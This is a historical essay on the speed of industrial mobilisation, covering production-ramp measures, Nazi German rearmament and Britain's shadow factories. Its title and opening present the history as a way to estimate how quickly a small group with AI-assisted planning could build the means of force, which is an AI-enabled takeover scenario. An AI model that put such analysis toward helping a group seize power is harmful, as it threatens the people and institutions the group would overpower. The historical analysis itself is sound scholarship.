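# How fast countries have scaled up weapons and drone production, and what it implies for AI-directed force

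## What a production ramp is and how it is measured

Industrial mobilisation means turning a country's factories, workers and materials to making weapons. Its modern history runs from German rearmament in 1933 to the Ukrainian and Russian drone plants of 2026. That history may help us estimate how long a small group would still need to build the means of force if AI gave it much better planning than anyone who might resist it. The estimate depends on which parts of earlier weapons programmes were slow because of poor planning and which were slow for other reasons. American planners in the 1930s expected to mobilise industry in 18 months, but many items took two to three years to reach full production, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank.

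A production ramp is the increase in output after a decision to make more of something. Its *lead time* is the time from that decision to the first usable units. Its *ramp rate* is how fast monthly or yearly output grows after the decision. A programme can have a short lead time and a low ramp rate, or the reverse. A workshop might ship its first drone in a month but then stay at fifty a month because it can't get enough motors, while a missile plant might deliver nothing for three years and then double its output every six months.

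### The steps of a ramp

A ramp starts with a decision and money, which can both come quickly. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base...* (Loidolt, 2025) reports that the Pentagon received emergency funds for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles on 1 May 2022 and placed an order within 20 days. The Pentagon and the manufacturer later expected delivery in mid-2026 or later, partly because suppliers had stopped selling components of the missile's seeker and engineers had to redesign them.

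The measured length of a ramp depends on the date of the decision, which is often debatable. Tyler Hacker's *Arsenal of Democracy* (CSBA, 2025) lists several possible starting dates for the American ramp in the Second World War, from the creation of new mobilisation agencies in May 1940 to the days after Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Deliveries of most munitions peaked between late 1943 and 1944, so the climb took at least three and a half years if measured from May 1940, or about two if measured from Pearl Harbor.

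The next stage is design, most of which a country can skip by copying a proven weapon, though this saves less time than one might expect. When the United States entered the First World War, Britain and France gave it plans, specifications, working models and complete manufacturing processes. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) reports that American firms still typically needed 12 to 18 months to get from the first order for artillery to quantity production. Poor organisation, which a better planner might have avoided, caused some of the delay, but most firms also lacked the equipment to use what the Allies had given them.

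The middle steps deal with that equipment. A factory needs a building, machine tools (powered machines such as lathes and presses that cut or shape metal parts), and jigs and fixtures, which hold each part in position while somebody works on it. It also needs trained people and a steady supply of steel, explosive, motors or chips. *Airframe Production*, a British engineering paper by Mensforth on the 1939–45 war, divides the cost of making aircraft along similar lines, into design, manufacturing facilities, tooling and materials. Tooling was an especially serious source of delay for firms making a complicated military item for the first time, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

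The lead time ends with the first usable unit. Production reaches full rate later, once every station on the line and every supplier can keep the same pace.

Many of these steps can overlap. Builders can put up a plant while engineers finish the drawings, and buyers can order steel and general-purpose machine tools before the design is final. Jigs and fixtures are harder to order early, because they fit one particular design and a late change can turn them into scrap. In a schedule for a typical fighter in AIA's *Planes*, an American aircraft industry newsletter of the early 1950s, the manufacturer could order production tooling and start on the detailed parts only after spending 24 months on the experimental models. The Air Force would accept its first production aircraft at about 48 months.

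The Pentagon overlapped production, testing and fielding far more when it bought mine-resistant trucks for Iraq. It also relied on existing vehicles and brought in 12 manufacturers. Cancian and colleagues count this as a success, but it left the armed forces with somewhere between 50 and 300 variants and subvariants, which they had to standardise afterwards.

### Capacity, output and deliveries

*Capacity* is what plants could make with full funding and supplies. *Output* is what they make, and *deliveries* are what the armed forces receive. Suppose a drone plant has the space, machines and staff to make 1,000 drones a month but can buy motors for only 600. Some of those drones fail inspection, others wait for batteries, and the army receives 450. Even if nothing at the plant changes, an official could report growth of 122 per cent by comparing last year's deliveries (450 a month) with this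 year's capacity (1,000 a month).

Real figures also differ depending on what is counted. By the end of the First World War, the United States had ordered 30,072 four-wheel-drive trucks, completed 12,498 of them and sent 9,420 overseas, according to Cancian and colleagues. A historian could report any of these numbers as the size of the truck programme.

Deliveries can also rise for a while when the rate of production has barely changed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the press reported a "surge" in American arms production. *The Industrial Base at War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that production expanded significantly only in consumables and small items, and that the increase came mostly from speeding up items already in the pipeline. A manufacturer can raise deliveries this way only until the pipeline empties.

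Capacity is the least reliable of the three measures because it is an estimate of output that has not happened. American budget documents give two versions. The "1-8-5" rate assumes one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most a contractor could make with existing or already planned tooling. When Cancian and colleagues collected these figures, they found an Army trailer programme with a maximum rate four times its one-shift rate, although a day has only three eight-hour shifts. A satellite programme had entered annual figures as monthly ones, so it appeared able to build 48 large GPS satellites a year when the true figure was four. A radar programme had listed four manufacturers for a single production line. These were official figures from the offices that ran the programmes, and wartime claims about an enemy's factories, or a government's claims about its own,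 deserve at least as much suspicion.

### Growth, doubling time and time to a target

Percentages mislead most when output starts near zero, as it does in nearly every ramp worth studying, and they are undefined when it starts at zero. A workshop that goes from 2 drones a month to 20 has grown by 900 per cent but added only 18 drones a month, while a factory that goes from 10,000 to 15,000 has grown by 50 per cent and added 5,000. American industry had completed 64 light tanks by the armistice of November 1918 and 799 by the end of the following March. The total rose twelvefold in under five months, but the fighting had already ended.

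A more useful measure is the *doubling time*, the time in which the rate of output doubles. If output goes from Q₁ to Q₂ over a period t, the doubling time is

d = t / log₂(Q₂/Q₁)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings: an eightfold rise is three of them, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A doubling time worked out from a handful of units is as fragile as a percentage. But it allows comparison between periods of different lengths, and it leads to an estimate of how long a programme needs to reach a given rate:

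T = L + d × log₂(target/base)

Here L is the lead time and the base is the rate of output when the first units arrive.

Suppose a new drone maker needs six months to deliver anything, starts at 100 drones a month, and reaches 800 a month nine months later. That is three doublings in nine months, so d is three months. If its target is 12,800 a month, it needs seven doublings from the base, and T = 6 + 3 × 7 = 27 months. Halving the lead time would cut this to 24 months, while halving the doubling time would cut it to 16.5. If the target were only 400 a month, T would be 12 months, and the lead time would make up half of it. So the value of speeding up design, or any other step, depends on how much production has to grow afterwards.

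T is the time to reach a rate of production, but an army needs a stock of weapons. If the hypothetical drone maker grows smoothly, it will have made about 55,000 drones by month 27, roughly half of them in the last three months. Cancian and colleagues calculate how long it would take to replace the American fleet of 639 Apache attack helicopters. Production runs at 98 a year and could rise to 144 after a lead time, which they assume is one year. Replacing the fleet would therefore take one year at the old rate and another 3.76 years at the new one. They warn that reaching the higher rate would probably take longer than they assume, because the lead times in the budget documents, which range from two months to four years, apply to any increase in production, however small.

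Output rarely keeps doubling at a constant pace for long. American aircraft production rose from about $225 million in 1939 to more than $16 billion in 1944. It doubled about six times in five years, or about once every ten months. Another five years at that pace would have taken it past $1 trillion a year, several times the size of the whole American economy at the time. Limits usually appear much earlier. The first doublings use idle floor space, spare machines and extra shifts. Later ones need new buildings and new suppliers, each with its own lead time, so output rises in steps rather than along a smooth curve. A design change can also cut output for several months while a plant *retools* (replaces or rearranges its machines, jigs and fixtures).

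Production sometimes falls because the customer wants fewer units. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives the example of Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but it had dropped steeply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. A forecast based on the doubling time that summer would have been badly wrong by Christmas.

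### Wright's law

Workers and managers get better at making a thing as they make more of it. The usual formula for this comes from Theodore Wright, who described it for aeroplanes in 1936:

cost = a × n^(−b)

In this formula, n is the total number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Cost can mean money or hours of labour. Each time n doubles, cost falls by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) calls this fraction the learning rate and cites a survey in which the great majority of measured rates lay between 5 and 40 per cent.

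Suppose the first aircraft of a new type takes 10,000 hours of labour and b is 0.322, which corresponds to a learning rate of 20 per cent. The hundredth aircraft then takes about 2,270 hours. The two-hundredth takes 80 per cent of that, or about 1,816, so the same workforce can build 25 per cent more aircraft a month than it could at the hundredth.

The n in the formula is the running total of units produced, whereas economies of scale depend on the current rate of production. A plant making a steady 100 aircraft a month goes from its 100th to its 200th in one month, but needs ten months to go from its 1,000th to its 2,000th. Costs keep falling, but each doubling of the total, and the saving that comes with it, takes longer than the last. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that if output grows exponentially, the running total ends up growing at the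 same rate. Cost then falls by the learning rate each time output doubles.

Learning alone cannot produce a steep ramp. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a fixed workforce must double its cumulative output slightly more than three times before its monthly output doubles. Faster growth has to come from more people, machines and materials. The formula also does not separate the effect of practice from everything else that improves over the same years. Lafond and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall in American wartime costs to experience.

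### Expansion, conversion and new plant

How long a ramp takes depends heavily on what was on the site before the decision. Expanding an existing weapons line is usually quickest, because the design, tools and trained workforce are already there and managers can add shifts or machines. American officials call this a surge, meaning an increase that relies on existing facilities and equipment. The possible increase can be small, however. The Apache line could raise output by only 47 per cent, although running three shifts instead of one ought to triple it, and Cancian and colleagues found limits on facilities and tooling in many other programmes. A line that has been idle for years, as the Stinger line had, may offer little more than a building.

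*Conversion* turns existing civilian plants, tools and workers to weapons production. International Silver, a Connecticut tableware maker, switched to bazooka components, bomb casings and shells during the Second World War. Civilian plants that could make weapons after a known delay are a country's *latent capacity*. The delay is easy to underestimate. An American ammunition chief pointed out at the time that car companies began work on a new model 18 to 24 months before announcing it, even though they were only switching from one car to another. Some weapons work also has no close civilian equivalent. The US Army concluded that it could not easily convert commercial factories to make explosives or fill shells, so it paid for new plants.

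New arms plants were built faster than is commonly assumed. CSBA reports that American shell-loading plants took an average of nine months to build, when no British ordnance plant had been built in under a year. That figure covers only construction, and the plants were for a fairly simple process and had experienced manufacturing firms ready to take them over. New construction also competed with current production for money and materials, so the government accepted fewer weapons in 1941 and 1942 in return for many more in 1943 and 1944.

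In practice, countries combine these routes. Converted metalworking firms made shell bodies and new government plants filled them, so a shortage at either stage delayed the finished rounds. Countries can also do some of the slow work before they decide to expand production. In the late 1930s the US Army began placing "educational orders", small contracts meant to teach a firm to make an unfamiliar weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. Winchester later estimated that its order for the M1 rifle had saved a year in expanding production.

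## Germany from 1933: rearmament after taking power

Germany did some of this slow work in secret during the 1920s. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft, but the army tested both at bases in the Soviet Union. Wolfram von Richthofen, one of the army's procurement experts, found a learning curve among German aircraft makers in his 1929 doctoral thesis, seven years before Wright published his formula. Budraß, Scherner and Streb report in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (2005) that the thesis became the basis of German armament planning from 1933. Arms production was still tiny when Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

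### Power before arms

The Nazis took control of Germany with lightly armed men and the powers of the existing state. Their militia, the SA, had roughly 400,000 members in January 1933, about four times as many as the army. It could beat up opponents and break up their meetings, but it could not have defeated the army. Hitler had tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923, but the police stopped him within a day. Ten years later he took office legally, leading a coalition in which his party held only three cabinet posts.

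One of those posts went to Hermann Göring, who also took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, which controlled the police in a state with about three fifths of the German population. In February he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, most of them from the SA and the smaller SS. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and police and militia arrested thousands of Communists. In March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval. By mid-July the Nazi party was the only legal party.

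The army could still have removed Hitler. He won it over partly by promising to rearm and partly by destroying its rival, the SA, whose leaders wanted to absorb the army into their own force. On 30 June 1934 the SS began killing SA leaders, using transport and weapons from the army. When President Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over his powers and every soldier swore an oath to him personally.

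New weapons played almost no part in the Nazis' consolidation of power. German plants built about 2,300 aircraft in 1933 and 1934 combined, many of them trainers, and the first tanks were just entering series production. The promise of weapons mattered more, because it gave the generals a reason to support the regime and put unemployed men back to work.

Germany decided to rearm soon after Hitler took power, though the output came late. Chambon (2026), in *Bombers and Bread*, quotes Hitler telling his ministers in February 1933 that the next five years must go to rearmament. In June the government settled on a programme of 35 billion Reichsmarks over eight years, or about 4.4 billion a year. Annual spending passed that average in 1935 and was almost seven times the average by 1939.

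### Spending, soldiers and aircraft

The spending figures below come from *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), and the aircraft figures are the ones historians usually give.

| Year | Military spending (billion Reichsmarks) | Share of national product | Aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1.9 | 3% | 368 |
| 1934 | 4.1 | 6% | 1,968 |
| 1935 | 6.0 | 8% | 3,183 |
| 1936 | 10.8 | 13% | 5,112 |
| 1937 | 11.7 | 13% | 5,606 |
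| 1938 | 17.2 | 17% | 5,235 |
| 1939 | 30.0 | 23% | 8,295 |

Other estimates of the military share differ by a few points, mainly because the regime hid much of its spending. The research institute DIW Berlin puts the share at 11 per cent in 1936, and Moorhouse's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* gives 20 per cent for 1938. The 1939 figures include the first months of the war.

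Aircraft output rose almost fourteenfold between 1933 and 1936, doubling about every nine and a half months. This growth is less impressive than it looks because output started low and the total counts trainers and bombers equally, though trainers are much easier to build. Output hardly changed over the next two years, then rose by more than half in 1939.

The army grew from 100,000 men to about 240,000 by late 1934, roughly 400,000 by late 1935 and about 520,000 by the autumn of 1936. Its peacetime strength then rose more slowly, to about 550,000 in 1937 and 730,000 in 1939. Hitler reintroduced conscription in March 1935, which built up a reserve of trained men, and mobilisation in September 1939 raised the army to about 3.7 million.

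### Money, workers and plants

According to Moorhouse, ordinary taxes and borrowing could not have paid for this rearmament in 1933 and would have made its scale public. The head of the central bank, Hjalmar Schacht, avoided both problems with *Mefo bills*. A firm that had delivered aircraft engines, for example, would draw a bill on the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Mefo), a shell company with almost no assets. The state guaranteed the bill, so a commercial bank would give the firm cash for it, and the central bank would buy it from the commercial bank on request. The bills could run for up to five years and did not appear as military spending in the government's accounts.

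Chambon calls the Mefo bills a parallel currency backed by government debt. Savers had little choice about lending to the state, because capital controls kept their money in the country and the regime held down consumption. Their savings built up in banks, which then held the bills. By the time Schacht stopped issuing them in 1938, the bills totaled about 12 billion Reichsmarks, equal to more than a third of military spending from 1934 to 1937.

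Germany had enough unused capacity in 1933 that creating money could raise output, not just prices. Real national income had fallen by about a quarter between 1929 and 1932. Fremdling and Staeglin (2016), in *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production*, record that registered unemployment was about six million at the start of 1933, averaged 4.8 million over that year, and fell to 1.6 million in 1936. They estimate that rearmament and civilian work programmes together supported three to four million jobs in both 1934 and 1935.

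Economic historians disagree about how much of the recovery rearmament caused. Albrecht Ritschl argues that the upswing would have been just as strong without Hitler or deficit spending. Chambon compared districts with and without air force suppliers and estimated that military spending explains about 32 per cent of the fall in unemployment up to 1936, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The cause of the recovery matters less for the speed of rearmament than the idle people and plants that the first few doublings could draw on.

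Aircraft makers took on workers fastest. The industry employed about 3,200 people in 1932, 14,800 by December 1933 and 126,700 by the end of 1937. Over the last four of those years, its workforce doubled about every 15 or 16 months. A secret Reich Statistics Office mailing list that Chambon found in the archives included 30 aircraft plants in 1933 and 88 in 1938.

The state bore most of the risk of expanding aircraft production. In 1933 it forced Hugo Junkers to give up control of the country's largest aircraft company, and it later owned all or part of several others. It leased plants to manufacturers and let them write off new equipment much faster than it wore out, which turned profits into hidden reserves. Budraß and colleagues found that by the late 1930s the aircraft makers had more buildings and machines than they could use.

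### Foreign exchange, steel and skilled labour

Germany imported most of its iron ore and oil and all of its natural rubber, and had to pay for them in foreign currency, which it could earn only by exporting. But arms plants were taking the steel and workers that exporters needed. By mid-1934 the central bank's reserves had almost run out. Schacht responded by rationing currency to importers and arranging trade with weaker countries through clearing accounts, a form of barter that used little foreign currency.

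The Four Year Plan, which Hitler announced in September 1936 and put under Göring, was meant to replace imports with domestic production. In a secret memorandum that summer, Hitler had demanded that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years. Göring's organisation invested in synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber and low-grade German iron ore. The plants took years to build, and building them used steel that could have gone into weapons.

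The government began rationing steel in early 1937, and the armed forces got much less than they had asked for. The army put off some of its equipment programme. Aircraft output rose by less than 10 per cent in 1937 and fell by about 7 per cent in 1938. Aircraft makers were also retooling for a new generation of fighters and bombers, so the annual totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from steel rationing.

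Hitler responded to the shortages by demanding even more arms. *Populo Spring 2019* quotes Göring announcing in October 1938 "a gigantic programme compared to which previous achievements are insignificant", which included a fivefold expansion of the air force. Within weeks the high command was cutting steel allocations again. In January 1939 the central bank's directors warned Hitler in writing that his spending threatened the currency, and he dismissed Schacht, the bank's president. The army had to cut ammunition production that year for lack of metal, despite a record military budget.

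Labour had also run short. Unemployment was negligible after 1936, and aircraft plants often could not find enough workers for a second or third shift. Junkers instead lengthened its working week from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 two years later.

Better planning could have eased some of this, perhaps by setting targets that matched the available steel and changing them less often. But Germany could overcome its shortage of ore and foreign currency only by exporting more, building plants to make substitutes, or conquering other countries' supplies.

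### Speer's "armaments miracle"

Germany's military spending reached 38 per cent of GDP in 1940 and 61 per cent in 1943, according to the History Learning Site (2012). Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942. By July 1944, Speer's own index of arms production had more than tripled despite heavy bombing, while the number of arms workers inside Germany had grown by only about 30 per cent. Output per worker therefore seemed to have more than doubled.

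Speer's admirers credited his reforms with the growth in arms production. He reduced the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, dropped cosmetic work such as polishing, and made firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government ended "cost-plus" contracts, which paid a manufacturer its costs plus a percentage. At 5 per cent, a firm that spent 100,000 Reichsmarks on an aircraft earned 5,000, while one that cut the cost to 80,000 earned only 4,000. Under a fixed price, the second firm would have kept at least part of the 20,000 it saved.

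Budraß and colleagues tested this account against the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They found that the Air Ministry had already switched to fixed prices in the spring of 1937. It set a price for each batch based on the costs of earlier ones, let the firm keep any savings up to a profit limit, and then lowered the price for later batches. Junkers faced three such price cuts in two years and raised its profits again after each one by reducing its costs.

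The ministry had also concentrated production on fewer aircraft well before the war. In 1938 it chose the Ju 88 bomber as one of its main types, and Göring told most of the large manufacturers to build it or make parts for it under Junkers' direction. The average Ju 88 took 100,000 hours of labour in October 1939, about 15,300 in August 1941 and about 7,000 by 1943. Most of this reduction came before Speer took office. Across the seven firms, output per worker grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, but by only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943.

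Workers' practice can't explain much of the learning, because Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year. Budraß and colleagues think most of it came from managers introducing assembly lines and more interchangeable parts. Learning also had to start again when the product changed. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg switched from complete He 111 bombers to Ju 88 wings and then to a different bomber, and its output per worker fell.

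By this account, Speer took office just as the Ju 88 plants had finished their slow start, about three and a half years after the aircraft was chosen. Output continued to rise because the firms kept adding machines and workers, many of whom were forced labourers. By September 1943 foreign civilians made up more than a third of the workforce at Junkers, and in March 1944 concentration camp prisoners made up 53 per cent of the manual workers at Oranienburg.

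Speer's index made the change look sharper than it was. His statisticians deliberately used January and February 1942 as their base, when output was unusually low, and they counted repaired aircraft and weapons from occupied countries.

The aircraft audits test only part of Speer's record, since the Air Ministry kept him largely out of aircraft production until March 1944. They provide little evidence about his effect on tank or ammunition production. Yet aircraft output followed much the same path as the overall index, which is hard to explain if his reforms were the main cause of the rise in arms output. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) later revised the figures for the whole arms industry and again found no break in 1942.

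In *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze accepts that the increase under Speer was real but denies that brilliant management caused it. Monthly aircraft production rose from 1,323 in February 1944 to 3,538 in September, after Speer's officials and the Air Ministry set up a joint Fighter Staff. American bombers attacked all the major aircraft factories that February, so the increase started from another low base. Measured by weight, output only doubled between February and July, because the plants were building more small fighters.

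Even the simplest fighter took six months to build from raw material. Much of the increase up to July must therefore have come from workers and engine capacity that the Air Ministry had secured in 1943. The Fighter Staff added a 72-hour week, concentration camp labour and capacity taken from tank production. The Flossenbürg camp and its satellites, which made parts for Messerschmitt fighters, killed at least 20,000 people. Many of the aircraft were outdated, and by then the air force was losing about half its fighters every month.

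Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that any modern industrial economy will show economies of scale if a government gives it single targets and moves resources as ruthlessly as Speer did. Sudden jumps in the output of one weapon therefore need careful interpretation, since they may have depended on resources taken from another programme.

### How other governments responded

A regime that takes power first and arms later is vulnerable for several years to stronger neighbours that could stop it. On 3 February 1933 Hitler told his generals that the build-up would be the most dangerous period and would show whether France had real statesmen. If it did, he said, France would attack. He faced no such danger at home once the police and militia had broken the opposition and the army had sworn loyalty. This order of events also matters for judging how soon a group using AI would need its own factories.

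The secrecy was never complete, and Hitler dropped much of it in March 1935 by announcing the air force and conscription. He then exaggerated the air force's strength, telling two visiting British ministers that it had already caught up with Britain's. Britain, France and Italy condemned the breach of the treaty, but two months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. France did not use its much larger army when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936.

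British military spending was 2 per cent of GDP in 1935 and 8 per cent in 1938, when Germany's was 17 per cent, according to the History Learning Site. It nearly caught up only in 1939, at 22 per cent. Poor intelligence was part of the reason, as British estimates of the German air force were too low until about 1936 and too high after that. But Tooze argues in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?* that the slowness was largely deliberate. British leaders wanted to protect the economy for a long war and relied on advanced naval and air forces, for which they were already preparing factories. That strategy helped Britain win the war alongside the United States and the Soviet Union, but it did not deter Hitler from starting it.

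## Britain's shadow factories and Soviet tractor plants: capacity prepared before war

While British military spending lagged behind Germany's, Britain was preparing *shadow factories*. The state paid for and owned each plant, and a private firm, at first usually a car maker, equipped and ran it for a fee alongside its ordinary business. The name referred to the firm's own works nearby, not to secrecy. Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, traces the idea to at least 1927, when the Air Ministry concluded that the aircraft industry was too small to supply a war. The ministry expected to call on outside firms only once a war had started.

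A budget deadline brought the plan forward into peacetime. At the end of 1935 the government was drawing up Scheme F, an air force expansion that had to be complete by 31 March 1939. According to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, officials moved £12 million of later spending into 1937 and 1938 to meet that date, without working out what the factories would have to produce. They would have to build about 4,000 aircraft a year, when the industry had delivered 893 in 1935. The ministry's top civil servant thought the existing firms could not do it and proposed bringing in the car makers.

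### Terms and fees

The air minister, Viscount Swinton, wrote to the car firms on 24 March 1936 (Forbes, *Democracy at a disadvantage?*, 2014). Hornby dates the decision to May. The firms started work without final contracts, which they signed only in November 1937.

Hansard (1937), the official record of Parliament, gives the terms the government announced that February. In the first year, five engine firms would get £24,000 each for building and equipping their plants, and a sixth, which only assembled engines, would get £20,000. The fee for an aircraft factory was £5,000. Once production started, the firms would earn £75 per engine and £200 or £225 per airframe (an aircraft without its engines), plus a share of any savings in manufacturing cost. The £75 engine fee was fixed, unlike the profit under Germany's old cost-plus contracts, and equalled about 4 per cent of the average cost of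 the first 500 shadow engines.

The ministry and the firms also haggled over land and extensions. Daimler wanted £1,500 an acre for the site of its shadow plant and settled for £750 in September 1937. The state did not legally own the land until February 1938, when the factory was already working. Humber, part of the Rootes group, enlarged its plant after the ministry had objected to more spending, then claimed £83,000. By December 1938 the ministry had approved about £11 million of capital spending on shadow factories.

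Germany used a similar arrangement at the same time. A state holding company owned the plants and leased them to subsidiaries of arms firms, which paid between half and two thirds of their operating profit as rent. According to Forbes, the arrangements were similar because manufacturers in both countries refused to risk their own money on plants that would sit idle in peacetime.

### The Mercury engine, 1936–1940

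The first engine group had to make the Mercury, designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company, for the Blenheim bomber and several other types. The ministry wanted 4,000 engines by April 1939 but could commit to only 1,500. Bristol and the car makers proposed that each firm make one group of parts and that two factories assemble the engines. The ministry preferred to divide the engine into just two sections and have each firm make one, so that the firms would learn enough to build whole engines in a war. Swinton also pointed out that, under Bristol's plan, a bomb on one factory could stop all production.

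The firms replied that the ministry's plan would double the cost of jigs, tools and gauges when British toolmakers were already stretched. Swinton gave way to save time. Austin, Standard, Rover, Humber and Daimler each took on parts that needed roughly 700 hours of labour per engine. Bristol and Austin assembled the finished engines.

Bristol specified the car firms' floor area and machine tools, sent them drawings and manuals for every stage of manufacture, and let their staff train beside its own workers. The firms installed a few machines as soon as part of each building was ready, so that key workers could practise and test the tooling while construction continued. They chose mostly general-purpose machine tools because 1,500 engines were too few to repay the cost of faster, specialised ones, and the design might still change.

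| Date | Progress of the Mercury group |
|---|---|
| March 1936 | Swinton approaches the firms; Bristol has only experimental drawings of the new version |
| November 1936 | The firms get authority to make 1,500 engines, plus spares |
| April 1937 | Revised date for the jig and tool drawings |
| June 1938 | 42 engines a month, 72 delivered in total |
| September 1938 | 96 engines a month |
| June 1939 | About 340 engines a month |
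| June 1940 | 747 engines a month |

The lead time was therefore about two years. Monthly output then rose eightfold in a year, doubling every four months, and levelled off in the summer of 1939.

Some of the delay came from making each firm depend on all the others. In February 1937 Humber had received 210 of the 3,000 jig and tool drawings it needed. It also had trouble making the blower, which forces air into the engine, and by December this problem threatened to delay the whole group. Humber reached the planned monthly rate in October 1938 but did not clear its backlog until July 1939.

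Government orders also limited output, and the plants could have made more before the war if they had received more orders. At the start of 1938 the firms were running out of authorised work, and the ministry's production director unofficially advised them to slow to the pace of the slowest firm. New orders came only after Germany annexed Austria that March. In 1939 the ministry held output at about 80 engines a week until war broke out, then raised its demand to 100 and later 150.

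Ritchie thinks splitting production of the engine between firms was right in 1936, since he finds no evidence that a shortage of engines delayed aircraft production in these years. The ministry nevertheless changed the arrangement for its next group, set up in 1939 to make Bristol's larger Hercules engine. Four car firms worked in two pairs, and each pair made complete engines, so that one air raid could not stop all production.

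The costs are good evidence that car firms could do this work. Their first 500 Mercury engines cost an average of £1,915 each, compared with about £1,490 for those Bristol made itself, but their third 500 cost £1,197 each. Aircraft firms were more worried that the car makers would learn enough to compete with them. Bristol insisted that they not use the scheme to enter the engine business permanently. Rolls-Royce refused to have its engines shadowed until late 1937, when it agreed on the understanding that it would manage the new plant itself.

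### Castle Bromwich

Kingsley Wood succeeded Swinton in May 1938. That month he met the car maker Lord Nuffield, reportedly to discuss rapid aircraft production (news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). Nuffield's organisation agreed to run a factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, with capacity for 240 Spitfire fighters a month. One of his companies had earlier dropped out of the engine scheme, so his managers had missed the training that Bristol gave the other firms.

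The budget doubled to more than £4 million, according to Birmingham Civic Society's *Blue plaque Spitfire factory*, but Castle Bromwich had not finished any Spitfires when Germany invaded France in May 1940. Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, created a Ministry of Aircraft Production under the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook. On 20 May Beaverbrook told Vickers-Armstrong, whose Supermarine works had designed the Spitfire, to take over the plant.

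Vickers found that the tooling at Castle Bromwich was incomplete and that the system for moving work through the machine department had collapsed. It ordered 24 more wing jigs, lent the plant experienced staff, and brought in the equipment maker Joseph Lucas to reorganise the machine department. The plant delivered 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. Output eventually peaked at 320 a month.

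Writers disagree about who was to blame. Leo McKinstry describes strikes and squabbles over pay, and quotes a memoirist who suspected political sabotage. Beaverbrook had the aircraft maker Richard Fairey investigate, and Fairey reported "a picture of extravagance" and an unwillingness to learn. But Fairey thought his own factory should have had the Spitfire work, according to a book extract in the online discussion *Fewer problems with UK aircraft production in the 1930s*. *Wartime Shadow Factory System*, by the Warwickshire industrial history society WIAS, instead blames Supermarine's constant design changes and calls Nuffield's removal perhaps slightly unfair.

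The Spitfire was hard to build. Its thin elliptical wing had already caused trouble for Supermarine's own subcontractors, and the RAF received only 132 of the 225 Spitfires planned by April 1939. But design changes don't explain why the machine department had lost track of its parts, and Ritchie's account of the takeover supports much of the criticism of Nuffield's management. He adds that the plant may have solved many of its early problems by the time Vickers arrived, in which case Vickers gets too much credit for the summer's output.

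Inexperience with aircraft can't be the whole explanation either. Rootes, another car maker, ran a shadow factory for Blenheims at Speke, near Liverpool. When Bristol was too busy to help, Rootes did most of the production planning itself and built one of the most modern aircraft plants in the world. *Shadow factories, shallow skills?*, a 2011 paper on work in these plants, explains that the spread of metal construction had made car making and aircraft making more alike.

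Castle Bromwich took about 25 months from Wood's meeting with Nuffield to its first aircraft, roughly as long as the Mercury group took to deliver engines. Vickers-Armstrong was much faster with a new plant at Chester for its Wellington bomber. It took on the project in the autumn of 1938, assembled the first aircraft in the last months of 1939, and completed 489 in the plant's first year of production. Chester mostly assembled parts from Vickers' main works and from subcontractors, whose machines and workers were already in place.

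The second Spitfire plant, at Castle Bromwich, limited the loss of output after German bombers hit Supermarine's works in Southampton on 26 September 1940. Average monthly output at Southampton fell from 121 Spitfires in the third quarter to 59 in the fourth. Output at Castle Bromwich rose from 39 to 76, so the combined total fell by about 16 per cent instead of half.

### British aircraft output, 1935–1941

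These are Ritchie's figures for military aircraft, by number and by weight.

| Year | Aircraft delivered | Airframe weight (million lb) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 893 | 1.9 |
| 1936 | 1,830 | 3.8 |
| 1937 | 2,218 | 6.5 |
| 1938 | 2,828 | 9.8 |
| 1939 | 7,940 | 28.9 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 58.8 |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 87.2 |

The number of aircraft doubled about every 16 months over the whole period, and their weight about every 13. Shadow factories built no complete aircraft before 1938. In 1939 Austin and Rootes built 970, or 12 per cent of the total. The shadow plants made a larger share of engines. In June 1940 the Mercury group's output equalled about a third of average monthly British engine deliveries that spring. The shadow plants' later share of aircraft is harder to determine, because from 1938 the state also paid for factories that the aircraft firms ran themselves. Hornby notes that a very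 large proportion of the record wartime deliveries came from state-owned plants of one kind or another.

British aircraft output almost tripled in 1939, but much of the capacity behind that increase had been built earlier. The main airframe firms had at most two million square feet of productive floor space in 1935. The industry had 4.6 million by September 1938, but did not use it fully because the new metal monoplanes were not ready for production. Ritchie doubts that more workers or machine tools would have produced many more modern aircraft in 1937 or 1938. The main bottleneck was design, especially a shortage of draughtsmen and technicians. Once the designs became more stable, output rose quickly in existing factories.

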